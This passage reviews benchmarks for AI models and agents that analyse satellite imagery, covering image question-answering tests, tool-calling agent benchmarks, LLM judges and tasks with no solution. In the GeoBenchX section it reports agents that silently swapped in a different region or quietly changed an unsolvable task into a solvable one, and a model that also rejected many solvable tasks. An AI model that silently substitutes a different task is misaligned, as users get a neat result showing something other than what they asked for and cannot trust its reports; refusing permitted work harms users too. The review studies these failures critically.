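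Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They drew 15 extra answers to each question a model had got wrong and checked whether all the answers were equivalent. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A better model or extra reasoning would therefore not necessarily make the filter more reliable. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) finds that reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent.

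The frequency of such errors depends on the questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions, with 50 attempts at each. When at least 80% of the attempts agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. The share of wrong references in GeoLLM-Engine is probably far lower, because zooming to Seattle is much easier than graduate-level science and nine out of ten is a stricter threshold. The actual share is unknown because Singh and colleagues designed the process to avoid human inspection. Checking a few hundred random tasks by hand would have given a decent estimate with little effort.

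Requiring a second model to agree might catch some errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. But Ding found that errors by GPT and Claude models overlapped more than chance would explain, so a second model wouldn't catch everything. Lee and colleagues brought people back for their later benchmark by having annotators check the solutions to 56 sample requests, though GPT-4o then generated the full set of 2,000 tasks from these.

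Shared errors can also distort rankings. If GPT-4 has a habit that is not clearly right or wrong, such as drawing Madrid without its suburbs, the reference will reflect that habit, and another GPT-4 agent is more likely to match the reference. With ReAct and examples, GPT-4 Turbo beat GPT-3.5 Turbo by less than half a point on Geo-ToolQA, where people checked the references, and by nearly eight points on GeoLLM-Engine. GPT-4 Turbo may be better at the newer tasks, but Singh and colleagues tested only OpenAI models, so there is no other developer's model to compare it with.

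The filter compares final states, so nine solutions can reach the same result through different sequences of calls. The correctness score would also penalize an agent for using a valid sequence other than the one saved as the reference, because it would count some calls as unneeded and others as missing.

### Length or type of task

One-call and ten-call tasks differ in content as well as length. Zooming to Seattle takes one call, and the agent only needs to recognise a place name. A ten-call task will usually involve loading an archive, filtering it several ways and plotting the result, so it uses different tools and has more arguments to get right. The fall in success from 100% to between 32% and 70% could come from the number of steps, the greater difficulty of each step, or both. Singh and colleagues don't report success by length within one type of task, which would help to separate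 these explanations.

APIFlow-Bench comes closer to isolating the effect of task length. Wan and colleagues built its short and long tasks from the same simulated systems, with the same tools. Excluding chains that no model passed, success across the 19 models fell from 92.9% on single subtasks to 74.4% on chains of 20. The comparison is imperfect because the last subtask varies with chain length, and the benchmark covers business systems with no satellite images. Still, it suggests that length itself lowers success, and that part of the much steeper decline in GeoLLM-Engine comes from the harder kinds of work in its long tasks.

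## Harder image-and-question benchmarks, 2024 to 2026

Writing questions about images takes much less work than building an environment with a live map, and most teams kept writing questions. *Data-Driven Vision-Language Models for Remote Sensing* covers more than 120 public vision-language datasets for EO and finds that researchers released more of these datasets in 2025 than in all earlier years combined. The better datasets test skills that RSVQA and its successors left out, and at least one team checked whether models need the image to answer its questions.

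*VRSBench* (Li, Ding and Elhoseiny, 2024) has 29,614 images with one caption each, 52,472 object references and 123,221 question-answer pairs. GPT-4V wrote the text from the images and the object labels in DOTA and DIOR. People then checked the text, spending about two minutes per image and 1,004 hours in all, and removed questions that contained their own answers. In DIOR-RSVG, the category alone is often enough to find the object, so Li and colleagues aimed for descriptions that pick out one object among several of its kind.

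### Twenty-three tasks instead of one score

*CHOICE* (An, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is designed to show which skills a model lacks. It divides EO skills into perception and reasoning, then into six groups, then into 23 tasks. It has 10,507 problems, all but 1,100 of them multiple choice. Because some models had already trained on DOTA and DIOR, An and colleagues collected new images, mostly from 50 cities on six continents. They tested 24 models, including VHM, a model trained for satellite images.

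| Group | Example of a question | GPT-4o | Qwen2-VL-72B | VHM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | Is this a radar image? | 84.5% | 85.5% | 75.1% |
| Single objects | How many roundabouts are there? | 61.6% | 70.2% | 70.3% |
| Several objects or dates | What has changed between these scenes? | 59.1% | 74.2% | 43.6% |
| Attributes | Which of these four images shows winter? | 53.6% | 63.4% | 39.2% |
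| Estimates | How many people live in this area? | 27.7% | 58.0% | 34.8% |
| Common sense | Which disaster caused this? | 90.0% | 91.4% | 74.4% |

The individual tasks are more informative than the groups. GPT-4o identified which cell of a three-by-three grid held an object 76.8% of the time, but its box passed the usual 0.5 overlap threshold for only 2.8% of objects. It could apparently locate objects roughly but couldn't convert those locations into accurate coordinates. VHM's boxes passed 59.8% of the time.

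Some scores mean less than the task names suggest. Real disaster images were hard to collect, so An and colleagues used an image generator to make all 200 of theirs. A model that recognises these generated floods may do worse on real ones. GPT-4o's 27.7% on estimates is also misleading, because it chose "can't judge" for 70.2% of the questions about population and other resources. In one printed example, the options include 146,944 and 163,315 inhabitants. Even an expert probably couldn't choose between these from a picture, so declining to answer some of these questions seems reasonable.

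### Counting and change over time

*GEOBench-VLM* (Danish, Munir and colleagues, 2024) covers 31 tasks with over 10,000 items, including radar images, multispectral images and series of images from different dates. Most questions have five options. The best of 13 models, LLaVA-OneVision, averaged 41.7%, about twice what guessing would give, and GPT-4o was just behind.

Counting was hard for all the models. LLaVA-OneVision got 43.8% of these questions right and GPT-4o 39.7%. Danish and colleagues made the wrong options by raising and lowering the correct count by 20% and 40%. For an image with 50 cars, the options would be 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, so a model that counts 46 can still pick the right one. This is more forgiving than requiring an exact count, and close to what many users need.

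The design also seems to have a loophole. If every question uses all four changes, the correct answer is always the middle number, and a program that sorts the options could get full marks without using the image. The models' low scores suggest that they didn't use this shortcut, but a model trained on similar questions might learn to.

GEOBench-VLM's tasks on change over time cover building damage after a disaster and crop types, which a model has to identify from a longer series of images. CHOICE has 200 image pairs, each with four descriptions of what changed. Qwen2-VL-72B picked the right description 84% of the time and GPT-4o 77%, which is surprisingly good given their trouble with single objects.

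The answer options may explain it. In one example, the correct description has a car park replacing wasteland, while the wrong ones have an office complex, a playground and a storage facility replacing similar empty land, so someone could answer by looking only at the second image. A stricter test would include options that describe the second image correctly but get the change wrong, for example by describing an existing car park as new.

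### Images too large to take in at once

*XLRS-Bench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses extremely large images and tests more than ten kinds of perception and reasoning about the same scene, from counting objects in one region to planning a route. An image of 8,000 by 8,000 pixels has about 250 times as many pixels as GeoChat's input, and splitting it into patches the size of GeoChat's would produce about 327,000 tokens. A model therefore has to compress the image, discard parts of it or zoom in on selected areas.

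The most recent scores come from Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models for Remote Sensing Image Understanding*, a survey and evaluation that covers work up to July 2026. They collected these XLRS-Bench results from two other papers:

| Model | Type | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GeoChat | Specialised | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o | General | 38.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General | 40.5% |
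| GPT-5.2 | General | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | General | 51.1% |
| GeoLLaVA-8K | Specialised | 51.5% |
| ScaleEarth | Specialised | 57.4% |

GPT-5.2 answered 76% of the common-sense questions correctly but only 30% of those that required counting across the whole image. Even ScaleEarth got only 41.7% of the counting questions right. A model can often infer the type of place from a shrunken image, but small objects disappear at that size.

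GeoLLaVA-8K accepts images of up to about 8,000 by 8,000 pixels and discards much of the background to save tokens. It was trained on 81,367 question-answer pairs about high-resolution images. When Ma and colleagues asked it for a box around the largest swimming pool in an image and showed it the format, it answered "A". It also scored only 35.1% on LHRS-Bench, where GPT-4o scored 67.8%. Its good result on XLRS-Bench is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a differently worded request.

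### Describing objects that nobody pointed out

A question such as "How many planes are near the right side of the runway?" reveals that the image contains planes and a runway. Wang, Xu and Tan (November 2026) argue in *RICapBench* that such hints make a model look more capable than it is. An analyst surveying a disaster area may not know what to ask about. Their benchmark requires a model to find the objects in an image without a description of any particular target, draw a rotated box around each, and describe its appearance and its position relative to its surroundings.

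The full dataset has 245,466 labelled objects in 26,854 images, and the test part has 16,605 objects in 1,930 images. Wang, Xu and Tan took the images and boxes from three public detection datasets. Qwen3.8-Flash wrote the descriptions, and people checked them. The score is a geometric mean:

RICScore = (DetA × CapA × RelCap-F1)^(1/3).

DetA measures how well the model finds the objects, and CapA compares its descriptions with the references. For RelCap-F1, a program extracts statements like "car, next to, building" from both texts. With *TP* matching statements, *FP* wrong ones and *FN* missing ones, the formula is

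RelCap-F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*).

If the reference has four statements and the model makes three, two of which match, the result is 4/(4 + 1 + 2), or 0.57.

The overall score is a geometric mean, so a low score on any one part lowers it sharply. LLaVA-OneVision-2 was the best at both kinds of description, but its DetA was 9.2%, so its overall score was only 21.1 out of 100. LocateAnything had the highest overall score, 31.7, with a DetA of 44.5%, although its statements about relations were the worst among the models trained for the task.

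| Model | Trained for this task | DetA | CapA | RelCap-F1 | RICScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocateAnything | Yes | 44.5% | 30.5% | 23.4% | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Yes | 24.6% | 32.3% | 27.2% | 27.9 |
| GeoChat | Yes | 3.3% | 28.4% | 25.6% | 13.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | No | 21.6% | 18.9% | 5.0% | 12.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | No | 17.5% | 14.6% | 5.4% | 11.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | No | 6.6% | 16.6% | 6.0% | 8.7 |

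The last three are recent commercial models, and their overall scores are very low. The other twelve models had trained on RICapBench's own examples, so they had learned which objects to label and how to phrase the descriptions. Much of the gap in the two text scores probably comes from wording. On DetA, which doesn't depend on phrasing, Qwen3.8-Max beat ten of the twelve trained models. It still detected objects poorly, so the task is hard, but the overall ranking is weak evidence of which model understands satellite images best.

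### Specialised or general-purpose models

Whether a model needs special training for satellite images depends on the test. Ma and colleagues ran the first three comparisons below themselves and took the last two from other papers. FIT-RSRC is a multiple-choice test about relations between objects.

| Test | Best general model | Best specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| RSVQA, high resolution (Philadelphia) | InternVL3.5, 73.3% | Falcon, 81.2% |
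| LHRS-Bench | GPT-4o, 67.8% | ZoomEarth, 64.1% |
| FIT-RSRC | Qwen3-VL, 64.3% | Geo-R1, 53.3% |
| VRSBench, boxes with 0.5 overlap | GLM-4.1V-Thinking, 63.8% | RSThinker, 90.4% |
| XLRS-Bench | Qwen3-VL-235B, 51.1% | ScaleEarth, 57.4% |

Specialised models lead on tasks that resemble their training, especially drawing boxes around objects. On the VRSBench box-drawing task, GPT-5 scored only 14.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 only 11.1%. General models lead on the two tests with more varied questions. Ma and colleagues conclude that narrow training improves particular skills without producing a general understanding of satellite images, and that developers should build on strong general models.

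Special training seems to help, though the comparison with general models has gaps. The VRSBench figures for RSThinker and its rivals come from RSThinker's own paper, and the general models are mostly small or old by late-2026 standards. Simple changes to a prompt can matter as much as special training. When Ma and colleagues added a single worked example, GPT-4o's accuracy at classifying Sentinel-2 images rose from 56.7% to 72.4%.

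### Right answers without the image

Lobry and colleagues had swapped in random images to see how much their model relied on the right one. An and colleagues went further with CHOICE and gave 19 open models no image at all. They report that the results were close to random guessing, which is true of most tasks but not all of them:

| Task and model | With the image | Without it | Random guessing |
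|---|---|---|---|
| Scene classification, Qwen2-VL-72B | 96% | 33% | 26% |
| Change between two dates, Qwen2-VL-72B | 84% | 32% | 24% |
| Attributes such as a vehicle's colour, InternVL2-40B | 61% | 55% | 24% |
| Counting, InternVL2-8B | 40% | 48% | 24% |
| Objects that aren't there, Qwen2-VL-72B | 67% | 100% | 25% |

InternVL2-8B counted better without the image than with it. Its score of 48% without the image is far too high to be luck over 500 questions, so some of the correct numbers must be easy to guess. Colours probably are too, since many cars are white. On attributes, InternVL2-40B scored 0.61 with the image and 0.55 without it. Chappuis and colleagues proposed a measure that takes the blind score as the lower bound, and by that measure the model achieved only 13% of the possible improvement, (0.61 − 0.55)/(1 − 0.55).

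In the last task, the model has to locate an object that isn't in the image, and the correct option is always that the object is absent. An and colleagues treat high scores without the image as a sign that a model is good at avoiding hallucination, but a model that always picks this option would score 100%. VHM scored 92% both with and without the image, and it may simply favor that option. Adding questions about objects that are present, with the same options, would show whether it does.

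They also reordered the options and gave credit only if a model answered correctly in every order, as Muhtar and colleagues had done for LHRS-Bench. Under this rule, Qwen2-VL-72B's score for estimating carbon dioxide emissions fell from 49% to 13%. It had scored 47% without any image, so the original 49% was probably mostly guesswork.

Models may also have seen the test images in training. An and colleagues covered the quarter of a DIOR-RSVG image that contained the target and found that several models still drew roughly the right box. This may be evidence of leaked data, as they concluded, but they show only a few examples, and a description that includes "on the lower right" also helps a model guess where the hidden object is.

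Ma and colleagues instead compared release dates and published lists of training data. They rate the risk of overlap as medium for XLRS-Bench, because some of its images come from public datasets and the strongest models came out after it. They found no sign that models had trained on its answers. They rate the risk as medium to high for the object-location tests, including VRSBench, which takes its test images from the validation sets of DOTA and DIOR. Those sets have been public for years. However, exposure doesn't guarantee a good score. Geo-R1 was trained on a small part of VRSBench, and still only 26.1% of its boxes passed.

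### The case for testing perception alone

Despite these flaws, tests with a fixed image can narrow down the cause of an error, which agent benchmarks can't easily do. If an agent reports the wrong number of ships, it may have loaded the wrong archive, filtered for the wrong month or misread the image. If the image and question are fixed, the model must have misread the image or misunderstood the question. A developer can then work on the vision encoder instead of rewriting the planner.

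These benchmarks also take little compute or labor to run. An and colleagues ran their open models on at most eight consumer graphics cards, and grading multiple-choice answers requires no human or LLM judge. Other teams can rerun the same items whenever a new model comes out, which is much harder with an environment that depends on live tools.

Planning can't make up for misreading an image. If a task requires a count that no other source provides, and the agent gets such counts right 60% of the time, it will succeed at most 60% of the time even with perfect planning. Experiments in 2026 that separate perception from planning test this more directly. Some agent benchmarks, such as Geo-ToolQA with its perfect detector, don't expose this limit.

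An agent can use a specialised detector to find ships and planes, but there may be no detector for a half-built road or a collapsed pier. The agent also has to notice when a detector is wrong. One of Ma and colleagues' examples has 10 planes near the right side of a runway, and only 6 of 16 models gave the correct number. Nine gave other numbers, from 1 to 13, and one answered "several".

The tests are less repeatable than they should be. Kuckreja and colleagues reported 68.4% for the general model LLaVA-1.5 on the Philadelphia questions, while Ma and colleagues got 51.7% on a sample of the same questions. Ma and colleagues attribute such differences to the prompts and to how a program processes the answers. Even a full stop after an answer can make it count as wrong. Publishing the exact prompts and scoring code would mostly fix this.

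### Images that somebody else chose

For CHOICE's question about seasons, volunteers picked dates on which each season was clearly visible. For the questions about change, An and colleagues supplied two aligned images of the same place. An agent asked what people have built in a district since 2020 would have to find two cloud-free images itself and align them before comparing them. Ideally, both images would come from the same time of year, so that bare trees don't look like cleared land.

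CHOICE tests parts of this work. In one task, a model picks the clearest of four versions of an image, one of them cloudy, or identifies a type of noise. GPT-4o answered 56.4% of these questions correctly. The task is relevant to choosing data, but it supplies the four candidates, whereas an agent would have to decide where to search and when to stop looking for a better image.

Other questions require a model to estimate something that an agent could look up. CHOICE's population figures come from WorldPop, a public dataset. An agent with access to WorldPop should fetch the figure for the right area instead of estimating it from rooftops, and a high score on estimating population from images doesn't show that it would do this.

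The items are also independent, so a miscount in one image doesn't change the next question. This makes the tests easy to grade, but it means they don't measure recovery from errors.

The models that zoom come closest to acting like agents. ZoomEarth can call a tool to crop part of a very large image and inspect it in more detail, so its earlier choices affect what it sees next. But the full image stays available and unchanged, so if ZoomEarth crops the wrong end of a harbour, it can go back and crop the other end. An agent that resamples a file to coarser pixels and overwrites the original can't recover ships that were lost in the resampling.

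## The first tests of tool calls and code, 2025

In 2025, a few teams built benchmarks to test what an agent does. Unlike GeoLLM-Engine, these did not use a live map, and they came in two designs.

In the first design, an agent calls named tools, and researchers compare its trajectory with a reference that people wrote or checked. *ThinkGeo* (Shabbir, Munir and colleagues, 2025) gives agents satellite and aerial images and 14 tools, including a calculator and a tool that draws a box around a described object. *Earth-Agent* (Feng, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduces Earth-Bench, which has 104 tools and also covers raw spectral bands and finished data products such as temperature maps. *GeoBenchX* (Krechetova and Kochedykov, 2025) tests agents on the mapping work that analysts do for reports, and almost half of its tasks have no solution.

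In the second design, the agent writes code and is scored only on its answer. The code runs on Google Earth Engine, an online service that stores and processes satellite data. *The Cloud-Based Geospatial Benchmark* (Cardille, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) requires numerical answers. *Towards LLM Agents for Earth Observation* (Kao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents UnivEARTH, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions.

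| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agent uses | What researchers score | Best result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkGeo | 486 | 14 tools | Tool choice, arguments and final answer | 11.5% of answers |
| Earth-Bench | 248 | 104 tools | Trajectory and final answer | 66.0% of answers |
| GeoBenchX | 202 | 23 tools, and one for rejecting a task | Whether the solution is equivalent to a reference | 53% of solvable and 76% of unsolvable tasks, by different models |
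| Cloud-Based Geospatial Benchmark | 45 | Code | A number | 71% of answers |
| UnivEARTH | 140 | Code | Yes or no | 33% of answers |

ThinkGeo's result comes from its first version, which had 436 tasks.

### One trajectory, several scores

Suppose a user asks by what percentage the vegetation index of a district rose between July 2020 and July 2022. The usual index is NDVI, which compares the near-infrared and red light that the ground reflects:

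NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red).

It is high where there are healthy leaves. With Earth-Bench's tools, a reference solution could have four calls:

1. `get_filelist` lists the image files.
2. `calculate_batch_ndvi` computes the index for both dates.
3. `calc_batch_image_mean` averages each result over the district.
4. `percentage_change` compares the two averages.

ThinkGeo scores single steps mainly by tool accuracy, which is how often the model picks the right tool, and argument accuracy, which is how often it passes the right arguments. If a model makes four calls that are correct except that it gives the last tool two numbers in the wrong order, its tool accuracy is 100% and its argument accuracy is 75%.

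Feng and colleagues compare whole trajectories, using four scores:

- "Any order" is the share of the reference's tools that the agent called at some point.
- "In order" counts how many of the reference calls, starting from the first, appear in the agent's trajectory in the right order. Other calls may come in between.
- "Exact match" counts how many calls match the reference before the first difference. If the reference has *m* calls and the first *ℓ* match, the score is *ℓ*/*m*.
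- "Parameters" works like exact match, but the arguments have to match too.

The table applies them to six ways of handling the vegetation request.

| What the agent does | Any order | In order | Exact match | Parameters | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the four calls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Right |
| Lists the files twice, then makes the other three calls | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Right |
| Skips the listing because the file names are predictable | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Right |
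| Works out the percentage with a subtraction, a division and a multiplication | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Right |
| Swaps the two dates in the last call | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | Wrong |
| Swaps the infrared and red bands | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | Right, by luck |

Three of the agents reach the right answer by a valid route but lose marks for it. The agent that swaps the dates matches every tool in the reference but still gets the answer wrong. The agent that swaps the bands computes the index incorrectly, which reverses the sign of both averages but leaves the percentage change between them the same, so checking only the answer would miss the error.

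The last two scores can make an agent's work look worse than it was. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best parameter score on Earth-Bench, 31.4%. This is the average share of the reference that the model reproduced before its first deviation, and many of its later arguments may have been fine. Many tools also take an output file name as an argument, and under Feng and colleagues' definition of the score, a different file name would seem to count as a mismatch.

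### Matching the reference and getting the answer wrong

Shabbir and colleagues built ThinkGeo in about 500 hours of work, split among four people. Its tasks come from areas such as disaster assessment, city planning and air traffic. In one example from the paper, GPT-4o has to count objects in an image. It formats the tool-call arguments incorrectly, puts boxes in the wrong places, repeats unnecessary calls and gets the wrong count.

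Here are five of the eleven models they tested:

| Model | Tool accuracy | Argument accuracy | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106 | 73.2% | 37.7% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o | 63.8% | 33.3% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.6% | 18.8% | 6.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.2% | 0.3% | 9.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.6% | 0.0% | 11.3% |

Mistral-7B, a small open model, never got the arguments right but scored less than a percentage point below GPT-4o on answers, so some answers must be possible to guess. The answer percentages are all consistent with a total of 391 scored tasks, which would mean 45 right answers for GPT-4o and 44 for Mistral-7B. The gap is wider on a second answer score, under what Shabbir and colleagues call image grounding, where GPT-4o scored 20.0% and Mistral-7B 5.2%.

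Shabbir and colleagues also find that tool accuracy correlates with right answers more strongly than the other step scores do. But the correlation can't be very reliable, because there are so few models and they all get between 7% and 12% of answers right.

Earth-Bench covers a wider range. Its tasks need 5.4 steps on average, and those that use raw spectral data come with about 97 images each. Twelve people, most of them specialists in remote sensing or Earth science, produced the benchmark. For each task, they wrote a Python program that called the benchmark's own tools. They ran the program and recorded every call, with its inputs and outputs, as the reference trajectory, and used the final output as the reference answer.

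Feng and colleagues tested 13 models, including these:

| Model | Reference tools called, any order | Right answers | Calls made per reference call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.7% | 66.0% | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 78.3% | 51.4% | 2.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 71.0% | 50.6% | 1.9 |
| Llama 4 | 16.5% | 44.9% | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 65.7% | 43.7% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.8% | 20.7% | 2.7 |

GPT-5 gave the most correct answers, though DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 followed the reference more closely. Llama 4 hardly used the tools and still beat GPT-4o. On the tasks about finished data products, Llama 4 called 9% of the reference tools and got 60% of the answers right, while DeepSeek-V3.1 called 73% of them and got 50% right.

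This is probably because many answers are easy to guess. When Feng and colleagues took away all the tools and gave models only the question and the name of the data folder, they still answered about 37% correctly. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that models can't solve the benchmark from memory, which is true, but 37% is a high baseline. By the measure that Chappuis and colleagues proposed for question-answering datasets, GPT-5 achieved about 46% of the possible improvement over that baseline, (0.66 − 0.37)/(1 − 0.37).

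The clearest cases of an agent following the right steps but giving a wrong answer come from the 60 tasks on ordinary colour images. On these, DeepSeek-V3.1 called 89% of the reference tools, and on average its trajectory matched the first 72% of the reference exactly, but only 56% of its answers were right. Feng and colleagues attribute the wrong answers to the tools. An agent can call the same detector as the expert and still get a wrong count because the detector makes mistakes. Geo-ToolQA had avoided this problem by simulating a perfect detector. Earth-Bench is closer to real work, but its answer score does not separate the agent's mistakes from those of its tools.

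Good tools can also make an agent seem more capable than it is. On DIOR-RSVG, the older test of finding described objects, Earth-Agent scores 60.5 and GeoChat 10.0. Earth-Agent can pass the task to a specialised model, so its higher score is weak evidence of how well its language model understands images.

Feng and colleagues also ran every task a second time with a description of the solution steps in the request. Nearly all the models then matched the reference tools more closely, but their answers didn't consistently improve. Kimi K2 rose from 50.6% to 56.7%, while GPT-5 fell from 66.0% to 62.4%. GPT-5's drop was nine tasks and may be due to chance. Still, if following the expert's steps were the main difficulty, describing them should have helped more.

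Although GPT-5 gave the best answers, it also made the most errors of the four models whose mistakes Feng and colleagues counted. Most were badly formed arguments, which a tool rejects with an error message, so GPT-5 presumably corrected many of them. The trajectory scores give no credit for such corrections, and exact match penalises them if they take an extra call.

Accuracy was lower in very long runs. GPT-5 answered 81% of tasks correctly when it made three calls and 90% when it made four, but only one of the six tasks on which it made 19 or 20. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that models struggle with long chains of reasoning. But these figures count the calls GPT-5 made, which may be more than the task required, so a long run could also be a short task on which the model made a mistake and kept making calls.

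### More than one valid route

*OpenEarth-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that departs further from the reference than the valid detours above, because it writes its own tools. In one experiment, it received only six of Earth-Bench's 104 tools, all six of them pretrained models, and had to write equivalents for whatever else it needed. Its answers were about as accurate as those of agents with the full set. It would still score very low on a comparison of tool names, because the names of the tools it writes don't appear in the reference.

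Even experts disagree about the right method. Slonim, Slobodkin and colleagues (2026), in *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent*, asked three experts to write separate solutions to each of their open-ended problems. For four problems, the solutions were incompatible. On a question about water quality, two experts measured the cloudiness of the water from satellite images, while the third accepted only measurements taken at the water intakes. If only one expert had written the reference solution to such a problem, another expert's solution would have counted as wrong.

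A reference answer can have the same problem if it comes from one particular tool. One of Earth-Bench's tools for land temperature uses a fixed formula with three constants. An agent that wrote a more accurate method could get a different temperature from the reference and be marked wrong.

Krechetova and Kochedykov deal with this by allowing several reference solutions per task. One task is to compare freshwater use between African countries with and without "significant railway networks". An agent may map railways and water use separately, draw one combined map, choose a threshold and compute statistics for the two groups, or reject the task because "significant" is undefined. All four count as correct. This is much fairer than using a single reference, but someone has to think of the alternatives in advance.

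### How LLM judges decide

Several of these benchmarks use an LLM judge because a program that can check whether two tool names are identical can't easily determine whether two different solutions are equivalent. The judge receives the task, the reference, the agent's output and scoring rules, and returns a score, often with reasons.

ThinkGeo uses a language model as a judge only for the final answer. Its step scores come from GTA, an earlier general benchmark. GTA compared answers by matching strings, so a correct answer in unexpected words could fail. Shabbir and colleagues instead wrote evaluation questions for each task and had GPT-4o mini decide whether the agent's answer satisfied them, which suits tasks whose answer contains several facts.

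In GeoBenchX, judges compare an agent's solution with a reference solution. For the request "How many people live within 1 km from a railway in Bangladesh?", the reference might load the railway lines, keep those in Bangladesh, draw a zone of 1,000 metres around them and add up the population inside it. The judge gets the reference as a short piece of code with comments that explain which variations matter, along with descriptions of all the tools and examples of scored solutions. It gives the agent's solution 2 for a match, 1 for a partial match or 0 for no match.

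Krechetova and Kochedykov used three models as judges (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0) and averaged their results. In a comparison with human scores on 44 tasks, Claude's scores agreed with the human ones 91% of the time, GPT-4o's 86% and Gemini's 82%. These figures may be a little optimistic, because the same 44 tasks had been used to tune the judges. All three judges were also among the seven models under test, so a judge's scores could be biased toward its own style of solution, a problem that averaging reduces but doesn't remove.

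The judges also never check the final number, so an agent could make all the right tool calls for Bangladesh, misreport the population and still get full marks.

Agreement with one person's scores is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. Slonim and colleagues measured both. Three experts rated 69 trajectories as good, partial or poor, and so did a judge based on Gemini 3.8 Flash. The measure was Krippendorff's α,

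α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ the disagreement that chance would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. The three experts had an α of 0.56 among themselves. With the judge as a fourth rater it was 0.57, so the judge agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another.

That is a good result for the judge, though 0.56 also shows how uncertain the experts' own ratings were. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge's score differed from the experts' average by 0.20 per trajectory, but the differences went both ways and nearly cancelled out. A judge like this seems good enough to compare two agents over many tasks, but much less reliable for deciding whether an agent handled a single task well.

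Scores also depend on the rules in the judge's prompt. Slonim and colleagues told their judge to give no credit for steps that an agent said it would take but didn't, or for steps that used figures from the model's memory instead of retrieved data. Under such rules, an agent that rarely used its tools, like Llama 4 on Earth-Bench, would get little credit for lucky guesses.

### Tasks with no solution

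GeoBenchX has 202 tasks, 98 of which can't be solved with the tools and data provided. The unsolvable tasks look much like the solvable ones. For example, the data include stations of the American rail company Amtrak, so an agent could probably map train stations in the United States but not in Japan. The agent rejects a task by calling a tool named `reject_task`, either immediately or after looking through the data.

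| Model | Solvable tasks solved | Unsolvable tasks rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 43% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43% | 20% |
| o3-mini | 21% | 76% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16% | 62% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks like one of the best models on the solvable tasks, but when a task had no solution, it produced something anyway six times out of seven. Only unsolvable tasks can reveal this habit, because on a solvable task, an agent that checks whether its data are sufficient and an agent that always draws a map will both correctly draw one.

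Krechetova and Kochedykov describe how such failures happen. Some agents used whatever region the data covered instead of the region in the request. Others, without saying so, changed the task into one they could solve. These failures are arguably worse than an error message, because a user may not notice that a neat map shows something other than what they requested.

Rejections are only meaningful alongside the results on solvable tasks. o3-mini rejected the most unsolvable tasks, but it also rejected many solvable ones. A program that rejected everything would get at least 98 of the 202 tasks right, or 49%. Combining the two columns of the table gives GPT-4o about 51% and every other model less than 49%, so a single overall score would rank this program second.

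Trying an unsolvable task before rejecting it also uses extra calls. The reference for such a task is a single call to `reject_task`, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged about seven and a half. Some searching is reasonable, since an agent can't know what data exist without looking.

Whether a task counts as unsolvable depends on the rules. Krechetova and Kochedykov told the agents to treat data that covered only part of the requested area as unavailable, and not to ask the user questions. Many users would probably prefer a partial map with a clear warning, or a clarifying question. But the agents had been told the rules, so it is fair to test whether they followed them.

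Few other EO benchmarks include such tasks. Geo-ToolQA included false-premise requests, and Alipour Talemi and colleagues recommend adding more unsolvable requests to ThinkGeo, GeoBenchX and Earth-Bench. Slonim and colleagues instead removed clearly unsolvable problems and began every request with an instruction to work in "best effort" mode, because otherwise a refusal over missing data would look like poor reasoning. That makes sense for comparing analytical skill, but their agent normally declines when it lacks the data, and their results can't show whether it does so at the right times.

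### Code and numerical answers

An agent that writes code isn't limited to a list of tools, and nobody has to write a reference trajectory for it to follow. The 45 questions in the Cloud-Based Geospatial Benchmark come from a textbook on Earth Engine and from experts who wrote new ones, and cover topics such as deforestation, burned areas and heat in cities. One of the hardest questions involves a binary search over buffers, which are zones around a shape on the map. Its reference solution needs about ten rounds of several minutes each on Earth Engine.

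Cardille and colleagues tested leading models with and without a chance to run their code and correct it after an error. Models did better when they had that chance, and the best reached 71%. Versions that reason at length before answering beat those that don't.

An answer counts as correct if it matches the reference to two significant figures. This rule is simple and needs no judge, but it can be arbitrary near a rounding boundary. If a program rounds both numbers before comparing them, a reference of 1,449 hectares becomes 1,400. An answer of 1,351 also rounds to 1,400 and passes, although it is 7% too low. An answer of 1,451 is only 2 hectares too high, but it rounds to 1,500 and fails.

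Kao and colleagues chose yes-or-no questions because free-form answers are harder to mark objectively. The questions come from articles on NASA's Earth Observatory website, and one is whether the urban area of Naivasha in Kenya grew from 1986 to 2000. The agent has to pick a suitable satellite, find images for both years and write code that measures the difference.

In the first version, with 140 questions, the best accuracy was 33%, and the code failed to run more than 58% of the time. Kao and colleagues published a larger version with 408 questions in July 2026. These are four of the eight models they tested on it, with one attempt per question:

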